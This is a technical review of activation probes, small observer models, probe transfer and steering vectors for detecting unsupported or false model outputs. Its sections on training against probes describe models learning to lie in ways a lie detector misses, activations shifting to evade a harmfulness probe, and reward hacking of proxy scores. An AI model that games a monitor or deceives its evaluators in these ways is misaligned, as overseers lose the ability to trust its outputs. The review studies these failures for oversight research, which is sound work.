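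The probe did worst on the two writers that made the fewest errors. The estimate for GPT-4 is imprecise because it is based on only 42 unsupported answers, but the probe's default threshold clearly didn't suit either writer. Its F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 0.76 overall and 0.40 on these two. Using the probe on a writer that makes few errors would require a new threshold, and choosing one takes some labelled answers from that writer or at least a good estimate of its error rate.

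Rathmayr and colleagues also retrained the probe leaving out one writer at a time. They estimate that this changes AUROC by no more than about 0.02, which is good evidence that the probe doesn't need examples from the writer it checks. But all six writers are models from 2023, and newer models may make subtler mistakes.

Changing the material affected the probes' performance more than changing the writer. On HaluEval, another collection of supported and unsupported text, the probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, but only 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores. It does contain summaries, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the even lower scores for summaries.

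### Why the observer's size matters so little

The 14B observer has almost five times as many parameters as the 3B one, but its AUROC was only 0.015 higher. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) reports a similar pattern over a wider range of model sizes. Its seven observers had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the best AUROC for each on RAGTruth fell between 0.814 and 0.837. The smallest, a 0.5B Qwen model, scored 0.825, slightly above an 8B Llama model.

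Their method computes 18 kinds of measurement from the observer's internals and the text, rather than probing the averaged activations, and combines several classifiers trained on these measurements. The most useful ones come from attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. These measure how strongly each head attends to the source passage while processing the answer, and how widely it spreads that attention. In one of the classifiers, they accounted for more than 88% of the measurements' total importance.

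Size probably matters so little because the observer has the passage. If the passage gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 and the answer gives 1923, the observer can detect the mismatch without knowing anything about the bridge. Comparing two texts is much easier than recalling facts, and even a very small model can do it fairly well.

However, part of the similarity between observers may come from Singh and colleagues' method. Three of its measurements are the same whichever observer reads the answer: the score of a separate model trained to detect unsupported text, the answer's relative length, and the share of words it has in common with the passage. These shared measurements would narrow the differences between observers. The importance of the attention measurements suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but removing the shared measurements and comparing the observers again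 would test it directly.

Singh and colleagues also report results for each writer, but their processed data no longer included the writers' names, so they divided the answers into artificial groups. Those results therefore can't show whether the method works equally well for every writer.

The observers differed slightly more on medical answers, with AUROCs from 0.952 for a 1.4B Pythia model to 0.990 for a 7B Qwen model. Singh and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger models' medical knowledge. But the 0.5B Qwen model reached 0.974, higher than the 1.4B Pythia model, so the particular model matters as well as its size.

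### Supported versus true

An observer that checks an answer against a passage doesn't check whether the passage is right. If the passage wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the observer can accept "Sydney" as the correct answer.

| Answer | Supported by the passage? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The capital is Sydney | Yes | No |
| The capital is Canberra | No | Yes |

A perfect grounding probe would accept the false answer and reject the true one. Even when everything in the passage is true, the probe should reject a correct fact that the writer added from memory. This suits a company that wants its assistant to stick to the company's documents. It is less useful for supervising a strong model on hard questions, because often nobody has a reliable passage that settles them.

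Rathmayr and colleagues provide some evidence that detecting correct answers is different from detecting supported ones. They trained probes on at least 100,000 question-and-answer pairs without passages, labelled by how closely each answer matched the reference answer. On RAGTruth, these probes had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.72. Other differences between these probes and the grounding probes explain part of the drop. But their AUROCs were still 0.08 to 0.21 lower than those of grounding probes that also lacked the projection, despite many times more training data.

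### Reading without a passage

Without a passage, the observer has to rely on what it learned in training or can infer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained detectors on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to find made-up names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training data by checking each item on the web. Its labels matched a human checker's on 84% of a sample of 50, so they are fairly noisy. The detectors used small trainable additions to each model's weights, which made them more accurate than plain linear probes.

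Obeso and colleagues trained each detector on its own model's answers and tested it on other models' answers, where the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's text, and every detector did worse on text from larger models. The researchers suggest that large models state correct facts that small models don't know, so detectors built on small models can't distinguish those facts from inventions. That is probably right, although the detectors built on larger models also had larger trainable additions, which could account for some of their advantage.

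Small observers may have done as well as they did partly by detecting unfamiliarity. A model's activations can indicate whether it saw a name in pretraining. An invented court case is unfamiliar to every model, so even a small observer could flag it. But an observer relying on unfamiliarity would also flag real cases it had never encountered, and a strong writer model will mention more of those than a weak one.

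The method also has trouble detecting false relationships between real things, such as "Marie Curie discovered penicillin", which contains no made-up name. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but their detectors did fairly well at identifying wrong answers to maths problems, so the detectors may pick up more than invented names.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information an outside observer misses. The researchers gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions without the answers, and trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether another would answer correctly. On maths questions, these probes did about as well as probes on the answering model itself. The same was true for most of the models on factual questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), which used models with 3 to 72 billion parameters,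 likewise found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness.

This could be because models tend to find the same questions hard. The models in the Ashuach study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where only one model was right. A probe on the answering model had an advantage of about 5% on the factual questions, but still had none on maths.

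The factual result suggests that a model's activations indicate whether it can recall a particular fact, which an outsider can't learn from the question. The 5% loss applies only to questions where the observer's own ability is a misleading guide, so the average loss over all questions is smaller. But the models were similar in size. A strong model and a weak observer would disagree more often, and supervision is hardest on the questions where they disagree.

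Small observers can also grade reasoning. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an 8B Llama model solve maths and science problems. They then trained probes on observers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to grade the solutions without reference answers. The probes' weighted F1 scores were roughly 80% to 90% for separating good solutions from bad ones, and 50% to 60% for predicting a grade from 1 to 5. On most tasks, the probes scored more than 20 points higher than the same observer did when asked for a grade.

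Li and colleagues argue that evaluating an answer takes much less capacity than producing one. However, their labels came from DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, so the results show that small models can reproduce its grades. If DeepSeek-V3 marks a convincing but wrong solution as correct, a probe that matches its grades perfectly will do the same. The setup is also the reverse of weak supervision, because the stronger model supplied the labels for the weaker one.

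### From grading to training

The simplest way to train on an observer's scores is to filter the data once. Li and colleagues used probes on a 1.7B observer to rank the 8B model's solutions, then trained a 7B Llama-2 model on the highest-ranked ones. Using DeepSeek-V3's own rankings gave similar results, and both methods generally beat random selection. A small observer can therefore help train a model several times its size, at least when a much stronger model provides the probe's labels.

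In reinforcement learning, the probe's score becomes part of the reward, but the score is only a proxy for truth. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how optimising a proxy can make outputs look better while making them worse by the standard developers care about. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

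For example, suppose a model's answers fall into three groups:

| Type of answer | Share | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| True | 60% | 0.80 |
| Plainly false | 39% | 0.30 |
| False, in wording that misleads the probe | 1% | 0.95 |

This probe's AUROC is 0.975, because a true answer outscores 39 of every 40 false ones. Now suppose that the model writes n answers and we keep the one with the highest score. We get a misleading answer whenever there is at least one among the n, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The chance that the chosen answer is true is then

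| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen one is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 1% |

Using the probe to select answers helps a lot when the selection is light but does severe harm when it is heavy. Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because it also makes the misleading wording more common. The probe's AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it is measured on typical text and the problem comes from answers that were rare before training.

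### Feature rewards in practice

Probe rewards can work well. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a 12B Gemma model to correct its own factual errors. Their system first uses probes to find claims that are probably false. The model then chooses whether to keep, retract or correct each one, and other probes score the retractions and corrections. These reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads what the model in training writes. The frozen copy is an outside reader, but it is the same size as the model in training.

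The full system reduced false claims by 58%. The researchers divide this into three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the corrections themselves.

The 58% reduction therefore overstates what the reward achieved. The original model got a reduction of roughly 31% with the same error-finding probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning. The 58% figure also relies on writing 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to choose among them.

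There was little sign of over-optimisation. When the researchers used the probes to choose among the original model's corrections, the success rate kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 256. With 256 candidates, it was nearly 15 points higher than when the model graded its own corrections in words. The trained model also made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't reduced its errors just by saying less.

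Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, provided both the labels for the probes and the final evaluation, so if training taught the model to make errors that Gemini misses, the evaluation would miss them too. The researchers checked many labels by hand, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The probes' main advantage is their low cost. Computing their rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

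Even a mediocre probe can be useful as one part of a reward. In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a system that answers questions from retrieved passages. Its reward combined the answer's overlap with a reference answer and a penalty from a frozen classifier applied to the generating model's own attention heads. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.76 on data like its training data. With an 8B Qwen model, 21% of the system's RAGTruth answers contained unsupported claims, versus 32% for the best competing system. The two systems differ in other ways, so the classifier may not account for the whole improvement.

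The reference answers probably make this reward harder to exploit, because misleading the classifier earns little reward if the answer is wrong. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a stricter combination. A frozen base model reads the reasoning of the model being trained, and a probe estimates how much of that reasoning is for show. If the estimate is above a threshold, the answer gets no reward. Otherwise, an automatic correctness check determines the reward. The probe can only take reward away, so a wrong answer gets none even if its reasoning passes the probe. Both designs need known correct answers, which weak supervision is meant to do without.

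### When training teaches evasion

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case in which training can reward a model for lying. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful response and a deceptive one. A lie detector, trained on 5% of the data, read the activations of the original 8B Llama model. A simulated human rater then compared the responses, assigning a value of 1 to a truthful response, −1 to a lie that the detector caught, and 2 to a lie that it missed. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the rater's choices and used it to train the language model.

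The results depended on the detector's sensitivity and the training method:

| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses | 57% | 93% |
| Direct training on the rater's choices | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, the model switched to lying almost all the time once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. This is much earlier than we would expect if the model lied indiscriminately. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth

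2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which exceeds the value of the truth only when t is below one third. At 57%, the average lie is worth 0.29, so honesty should pay better. The model must have found the particular kinds of lie that the detector misses, and Cundy and Gleave confirm that the trained models' lies nearly always escaped it.

Direct training on the rater's choices gave the model less opportunity to find such lies, because it never tried out responses of its own. A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model's behaviour also reduced the rate of deception, bringing it close to zero with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. With a very weak penalty, every response followed the same odd template, which began with a remark about responding with caution.

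These experiments deliberately rewarded undetected lies, so they are harsher than a setting like that of Prasad and colleagues, where the reward doesn't specifically favour false claims. But raters who can't check an answer may well prefer a pleasing false answer to a disappointing true one. An observer that misses a third of such falsehoods could then make the problem worse by training the model to produce the ones it misses.

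### What a frozen observer prevents

If a probe reads the activations of the model being trained, training can improve the probe's score by changing what the model writes, or by changing its activations while the text stays much the same. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports an example of the second, in which training against a fixed probe for harmful content moved the model's activations across the probe's boundary while most of its text remained harmful. A separate frozen observer model prevents this, because its activations depend only on the text it reads.

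A model can still learn to write text that misleads the probe when the observer is frozen. Cundy and Gleave's detector read only the original model's activations, and the trained models still evaded it through their wording. Freezing also leaves the probe's blind spots in place throughout training. Prasad and colleagues think the correct behaviour was easier to learn than evasion in their experiment, but acknowledge that more training might change this.

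One response is to keep updating the probe as the model changes. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* warns that this could produce models whose activations no probe can read. It argues that if the probe stays fixed during training, researchers can probably still train a new one afterwards. In the experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), however, continuously updated probes improved the model's behaviour, and the property they measured remained easy to read from its activations.

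A separate observer avoids this risk because training never changes the observer. Updating the probe would mean collecting the strong model's latest answers, labelling them correctly and retraining the probe on them. The main obstacle is the cost of the labels, and correct labels aren't available for questions that nobody can check.

Developers can also keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the result. Cundy and Gleave recommend this, and *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that training on one monitoring method can be a reasonable tradeoff as long as other reliable methods remain. In the lie-detector experiments, even the original detector remained somewhat useful, because many of the deceptive responses scored just below its threshold but well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

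A weaker observer creates a further problem, which Prasad, Cundy and their colleagues avoided because their observers were copies of the model they were training. If the observer gives low scores to true claims it doesn't recognise, the strong model can get more reward by omitting them or replacing them with familiar falsehoods. It would then be learning what the weak model scores as true, much like the "human simulator" in the latent-knowledge problem. Counting the claims in each answer, as Prasad and colleagues did, would reveal the omissions but not the replacements.

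## Moving a truth probe from one model to another

When a small model reads a text, its truth probe can use only what the small model represents about that text. If the strong model's activations are available, applying the probe to them instead could draw on what the strong model represents. The probe must first be translated, because the two models store information in different coordinates.

The simplest obstacle is that the two models' activations can differ in width. Qwen3-4B's activations have 2,560 numbers and Llama 3.1 8B's have 4,096, so a probe trained on Qwen3-4B has no weights for 1,536 of the numbers in Llama's activations.

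Moving a probe between models of equal width is no easier, because training doesn't tie meanings to particular positions. Rotating all of a network's activations, along with the weights that write and read them, would leave its outputs essentially unchanged. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, and found that the rotation between any two looked random. A probe copied unchanged would therefore point in a random direction, which is almost perpendicular to the right one when each activation has 512 numbers. A tool for finding features in one copy did worse on another copy than always predicting the average activation. Once McCann undid the rotation, the tool worked nearly as well as on its own copy, so the information itself was still there.

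Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) name this difference in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. They call two sets of activations "similar" if the same examples are neighbours in both, and "aligned" if they also share directions, so that a probe trained on one works on the other without refitting. They use the terms for different languages inside one model, but the terms also fit McCann's copies, which are similar but not aligned.

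### The Procrustes map

To align two models, researchers run the same anchor texts through both and look for the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other. Let A and B be tables of the two models' activations, with one row per text, after subtracting each model's average activation. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that minimises

‖AR − B‖², subject to RᵀR = I

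The condition allows R to rotate or reflect the activations but not to stretch them. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses the method to match one model's activations across languages, gives the exact solution:

AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ

The first step is a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix AᵀB into a rotation, a set of stretches (Σ) and a second rotation. The second step discards the stretches.

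For example, suppose that model B's activations are model A's turned anticlockwise by 90 degrees.

| Anchor text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Here AᵀB has the rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0). The stretches are 8 and 2, and they differ only because the anchors vary more along model A's first axis than along its second. Removing the stretches gives R, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the 90-degree turn.

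If the truth direction in model A is (1, 0), multiplying it by R gives (0, 1) in model B. Suppose a true statement is at (3, 1) in model A and a false one is at (−3, 1), so the probe scores them 3 and −3. In model B they are at (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the rotated probe again scores them 3 and −3. The original probe, copied unchanged, would score both −1.

The method still works when the models differ in width, although R is no longer square. The number of anchor texts is a more practical limit. After centring, 600 texts can determine at most 599 directions, and the map discards any part of the probe outside them. Real models also aren't exact rotations of each other, so R is only the best approximate fit.

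### Six models and 30 pairs

The most thorough test is Alpman and Altun's November 2026 study, *Train Once, Transfer Where?*. It used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. Each model was a source for every other model, which gives 30 source-target pairs. The 600 unlabelled anchor sentences came from a reading-comprehension dataset. Alpman and Altun took activations from the last token of each prompt, at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

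On TruthfulQA, the transferred mean-difference probe kept 86% of the native probe's above-chance performance across the 12 pairs of Qwen and Gemma models, with an AUROC of 0.82. The median over all 30 pairs was 0.81.

Logistic probes usually do better than mean differences on the model they were trained on, but they transfer worse. To see why, Alpman and Altun tested probes on a scale between the two types. At one end, the probe discounts directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label, much as logistic regression does. At the other, it is the plain mean difference. These are the TruthfulQA results:

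| Discounting of high-variance directions | Native probe | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Almost full | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Slight | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| None (mean difference) | 0.87 | 0.82 |

A probe that discounts high-variance directions has to rely on low-variance ones, which tended to correspond less well between models in all 120 combinations of model pair and task. Low-variance directions are also hard to estimate from a few hundred examples.

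More source labels can make a probe transfer worse. With a probe that discounted heavily, increasing the source data from 30 to 300 labelled answers raised the native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra data made the probe rely more on details of the source model that the target doesn't share. A developer who tunes a probe on the source model may therefore make it less portable without noticing.

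### Why better-fitting maps transferred worse

Alpman and Altun compared the rotation with more flexible maps, including neural networks and ridge regression (a linear map that can also stretch). The rotation transferred probes better than ridge regression, even though it predicted activations less accurately. With 20,000 anchors, ridge regression explained 66% of the variance in the activations of new sentences, while the rotation explained 23%, or 41% if it could also rescale everything by one factor. Probes transferred by the rotation had an AUROC of 0.89 across four tasks, compared with 0.87 for ridge regression. With 600 anchors, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.81 for the rotation and 0.74 for ridge regression.

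The cause is that the flexible maps shrink small variations toward zero. About 97% of the variance in the anchor activations lies in a quarter of the directions. A map that has to reproduce ordinary sentences reduces its error most by getting these directions right, and its safest prediction for the others is close to zero. But about 20% of the native TruthfulQA probe's squared weight lies outside that quarter.

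Ridge regression kept about 88% of the size of components in the top quarter of directions and 12% in the bottom quarter. It would change a probe with equal weights on one direction of each kind from (1, 1) to (0.88, 0.12), turning it by 37 degrees, while the rotation would keep the weights equal. Consistent with this explanation, the cosine between the moved probe and the native one averaged 0.43 for the rotation and 0.09 for ridge regression with 20,000 anchors. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), which maps models into a shared space of labelled concepts, likewise got its best results from Procrustes.

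A rotated probe can still work well when its cosine with the native probe is low. On a task that separates hard maths problems from easy ones, the cosine was only 0.13, but the rotated probe kept about 95% of the native probe's above-chance performance.

The choice of anchor texts made a considerable difference on TruthfulQA:

| Anchors | Transferred AUROC |
|---|---|
| 600 dialogues | 0.78 |
| 600 reading-comprehension sentences | 0.81 |
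| 5,000 reading-comprehension sentences | 0.83 |
| Up to 600 unlabelled TruthfulQA answers | 0.86 |

The last set used the same prompt template as the test, which explains part of its advantage. The result is still encouraging for supervision, because someone who wants to check a strong model's answers will usually have plenty of unlabelled answers from it.

### Why sycophancy probes lost more

Unlike the truth of a statement, whether a model will give in to a user depends on the model. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to match the user's opinion, and tested them across four models. When the probes were moved from one model to another, the mean-difference probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and the logistic probe's fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

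Some of this loss has nothing to do with the map, because the source and target models give in on different prompts. To separate the two causes, Alpman and Altun first scored the prompts with the source's probe on the source's own activations, then compared those same scores with the target's behaviour. These are the results for mean differences:

| Probe and behaviour | User opposes both models | All prompts |
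|---|---|---|
| Source probe, source's behaviour | 0.913 | 0.781 |
| Source probe, target's behaviour | 0.800 | 0.758 |
| Transferred probe, target's behaviour | 0.798 | 0.707 |

When the user's opinion contradicted both models' usual answers, nearly all the loss came from differences in the models' behaviour (the drop between the first two rows). Across all prompts, the map caused about two thirds of the loss. These shares are rough because the data cover only 32 claims.

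One reason to move truth probes in particular is that what they are meant to detect, whether a statement is true, is the same in both models. A weak model's sycophancy probe, even if mapped perfectly onto the strong model, would still predict when the weak model gives in to the user, which may not be when the strong model does.

### From small models to larger ones

Most of the 30 pairs don't resemble weak supervision, since the source is often at least as large as the target. The clearest exception is the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the largest of the six models. Alpman and Altun separately report results for probes moved to it from the other three families, whose models have 4 to 9 billion parameters. The median transferred AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.84, against 0.91 for Gemma's native mean-difference probe, so the transferred probes kept about 84% of the above-chance performance. For the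 4-billion-parameter Qwen, whose sources were all at least as large, the figure was 78%. Moving a probe to a larger model was therefore no harder than moving it to a smaller one, at least over a threefold difference in size.

A supervisor could instead leave the probe in the small model and run the answers through that model. On the same questions, the four source models' native probes had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88. Their median was 0.87, slightly better than the typical probe transferred to Gemma. Averaging the directions from all the sources raised the transferred AUROC to 0.87, the same as the native probes' median.

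Moving the probe should help on questions that the large model can answer and the small one can't. TruthfulQA doesn't isolate these questions. A small model's probe may also have faults that remain after the move. For instance, if it ranks negated statements backwards, the rotation doesn't correct that.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, cover a wider range, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. They mapped one model's activations into another's space and applied the second model's probe for hallucinated answers to trivia questions. Their map learns which layers to combine, instead of pairing layers at the same relative depth. The AUROCs were modest:

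| Probe and activations | Same relative depth | Learned layers |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's probe, larger model's activations | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Larger model's probe, smaller model's activations | 0.664 | 0.693 |
| Models of similar size | 0.646 | 0.683 |

The first row corresponds to weak supervision. The learned map scores lowest there, and learning the layers gives almost no benefit. Whether a model hallucinates depends on the model as well as the question, so some of the loss may again come from models making different mistakes. In both studies, the capability gap between models is much smaller than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that motivated weak-to-strong research.

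### Anchor distances and deception probes

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes an activation by its angle to each of several hundred anchor activations and trains the probe on those angles, which avoids the need to fit a map. A rotation doesn't change angles, so in the example above, the true statement is 18 degrees from the first anchor in both models. The main version of the method joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, which avoids having to match layers between models.

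The probes predicted the correct option in two-choice questions from the model's activations just before it answered. Moving them between models with 3 to 8 billion parameters barely reduced their average AUROC on two sets of exam and science questions, where it stayed above 0.95. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 0.89 to 0.73. The high scores may partly come from detecting which option the model was about to choose. The same activations predict that choice almost perfectly, and on easy questions it is usually correct.

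When Alpman and Altun compared the two approaches with logistic probes on their four main tasks, the typical AUROC was 0.82 for the rotation and 0.71 for the angles. They used reading-comprehension sentences as anchors for both. The original experiments took anchors from the task's own questions, which may suit the angles better.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used similar anchor comparisons to move deception probes between models from three families, Qwen2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8B). Each model answered 24 factual questions honestly, then falsely under a role-play instruction. Nyoma represented the activations by their cosine similarity to activations on 48 neutral prompts and rescaled the results for each model. A probe trained on one family detected another family's lies with an average AUROC of 0.93. The average was 0.82 when the probe was trained on role-play lies and tested on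 another family's lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse.

But the lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, so the probe could have been detecting length. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained strong, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer to or from Phi-3 dropped sharply or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe was ranking the answers backwards.

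Nyoma found that the filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, so the padding may have introduced a new difference while removing the length difference. The Phi-3 result therefore doesn't show whether length explained the original transfer. Even for the pair where the probe still transferred after padding, the result shows only that a probe can detect instructed lies, and it may be partly detecting the instruction itself.

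Probes from different model families can also share more structure than a direct comparison shows. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scores each attention head of Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B by how well it indicates whether an answer is faithful to its context. The correlation between the two models' scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31 after a Procrustes rotation, still below the level for models descended from the same base model. The rotation was fitted to probe weights from both models, so the result is evidence of partly shared structure but does not offer a way to save labels.

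### Stitching two small Pythia models

Model stitching fits a map that lets one model's activations replace another's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m, two models trained on the same data. They fitted one affine map (a matrix plus a constant) in each direction on ordinary web text, with a penalty if mapping activations to the other model and back changed them. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated most with its own.

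They then applied probes from the small model to the larger model's activations, on eight classification datasets about general properties of text rather than truth. On average, probes that read whole activations were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model.

Chen and colleagues also tested probes that read between 1 and 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Without retraining, the transferred probes beat probes that used random features on most datasets, but they did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same transferred features, with labelled examples from the larger model, restored almost all of the native performance. The map had therefore carried over the relevant information, but the old weights no longer combined it correctly.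 When this happens, a small labelled set from the target model may be more useful than a better map.

### What a transfer needs

Transferring a probe requires labelled true and false statements for the source model, anchor texts, access to both models' activations and a rule for matching layers. The choice of layer can greatly affect the result. When Alpman and Altun moved from 60% of the way through the models to the halfway point, the transferred AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in the Qwen and Gemma pairs. The native AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.81, so someone checking only native accuracy on the source model would have had little warning of the larger drop.

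The transferred direction keeps its sign, which is an advantage over contrast-consistent search, but it still needs a threshold. On a task that separates unsafe requests from safe ones, Alpman and Altun used safe prompts from a different dataset to set a threshold that should have flagged 5% of safe requests, but it flagged 31%. A native probe flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the change of dataset. When they set the threshold on safe requests from the task itself, the transferred probe flagged about 5% of the safe requests and caught 81% of the unsafe ones. For a truth probe, the equivalent of those safe requests would be a sample of the strong model's answers that someone has confirmed to be true.

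Anyone who can confirm answers can also train a new probe. Alpman and Altun first estimated that the transferred TruthfulQA probe was worth about 21 labelled answers, but a second set of random draws put it at 13. These are the AUROCs from the second set, in which a probe from a single source reached 0.80:

| Labelled answers in the target | Best native probe |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.77 |
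| 16 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 0.88 |

Starting from the transferred direction and adjusting it with 16 labels gave 0.83, slightly better than using either the direction or the labels alone. The advantage disappeared with 64 labels, and the combination didn't help consistently on the other tasks.

A more basic objection to moving the probe for weak supervision is that it may be unnecessary. If the labelled statements used to train the probe are still available, researchers can use them to train a probe directly on the strong model, without the small model.

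## Steering a larger model along a small model's truth direction

Anyone with labelled statements can compute a steering vector directly in the strong model, so taking the vector from a small model needs some other justification. An early proposal on an online forum suggested one, using the example of a vector that makes a model write detective stories. The experimenter would find this vector in GPT-2 small, fit a linear map from layer 3 of 12 in that model to layer 12 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, and add the mapped vector to the larger model's activations.

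The method was proposed because a powerful model might be deceptive, and a vector computed from a deceptive model's own activations may not do what the experimenter wants. For example, a vector meant to represent truth might really represent what the evaluator hopes to hear. If a vector from a simpler model has the intended effect after it is mapped to the larger model, that is some evidence that the two models share the concept, because nobody chose the vector or the map for its effect on the larger model's text. The proposal predicted that GPT-2 small would be too weak for this and suggested trying GPT-2 XL and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna instead.

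The argument is weaker for truth than for detective stories. Anyone can check whether steering produced a detective story, but people can't check whether it made answers truer on questions they can't answer themselves. The small model's direction may also partly track common belief. If so, the map would probably send it to the strong model's representation of common belief, even if the strong model represents truth separately.

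### ConTrans

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CONTRANS*, tried a similar method with honesty. They used 7B models to steer models with 13 and about 70 billion parameters:

1. They put an instruction to pretend to be an honest person before each TruthfulQA question, and an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one before a second copy. They ran both through the chat version of the 7B model. The honesty vector at each layer is the mean difference between the two sets of final-token activations.
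2. They ran 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia through the small and large models and fitted the matrix F that minimises ‖h_small F − h_large‖². Unlike a Procrustes rotation, F can stretch and shrink the activations.
3. They multiplied the honesty vector by F and by a chosen strength, then added it to the larger model's activations.

The larger models were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions or behave well. The test was TruthfulQA's single-answer format, MC1, in which a model gets a question right if it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than any of the wrong ones. These are the results for Llama 2:

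| Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9% | 22.1% |
| Base model with an instruction not to lie | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| Base model with output scores adjusted by small models | 30.6% | 31.8% |
| Base model with a vector from the aligned model of its own size | 35.9% | 28.0% |
| Base model with a vector from the aligned 7B model | 36.5% | 33.9% |
| Aligned model without steering | 36.8% | 30.2% |

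The third row is the most useful baseline because it uses the small models' outputs instead of their activations. This baseline method adds the difference between the output scores of an aligned small model and an unaligned one to the large model's scores. The honesty vector did better by 5.9 points at 13B and 2.1 points at 70B, but with the original 13B LLaMA the two methods were almost tied, at 30.8% and 30.6%. The test has 817 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

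The 7B model's vector worked better in the 70B model than a vector from the 70B model's own aligned version. The difference was larger when Dong and colleagues steered models that were already aligned. The aligned Llama 2 13B's score fell from 36.8% to 29.8% with its own honesty vector, but rose to 39.1% with the 7B model's vector. Two other aligned 13B models showed the same pattern. This fits the suspicion, raised in the forum proposal, that a strong model's own vector may not be trustworthy, but nothing suggests that these models were deceptive. An unsuitable steering strength could also explain the results.

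Vectors from unaligned 7B models raised Llama 2 13B only to 25.1%, a gain of 7.2 points instead of 18.6. Dong and colleagues conclude that models form such concepts in pretraining and that alignment training then activates them. A simpler explanation is that base models are bad at following instructions, so telling one to pretend to be honest or dishonest changes its activations less.

A less accurate source model can provide a better steering vector. The aligned Mistral 7B scored 35.1% and the aligned Llama 2 7B scored 31.2%, but Mistral's vector raised the original LLaMA 7B from 17.6% to 21.4%, while Llama 2's raised it to 25.1%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to Llama 2 being more similar to the original LLaMA in architecture and amount of pretraining data.

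### How much of the gap ConTrans recovered

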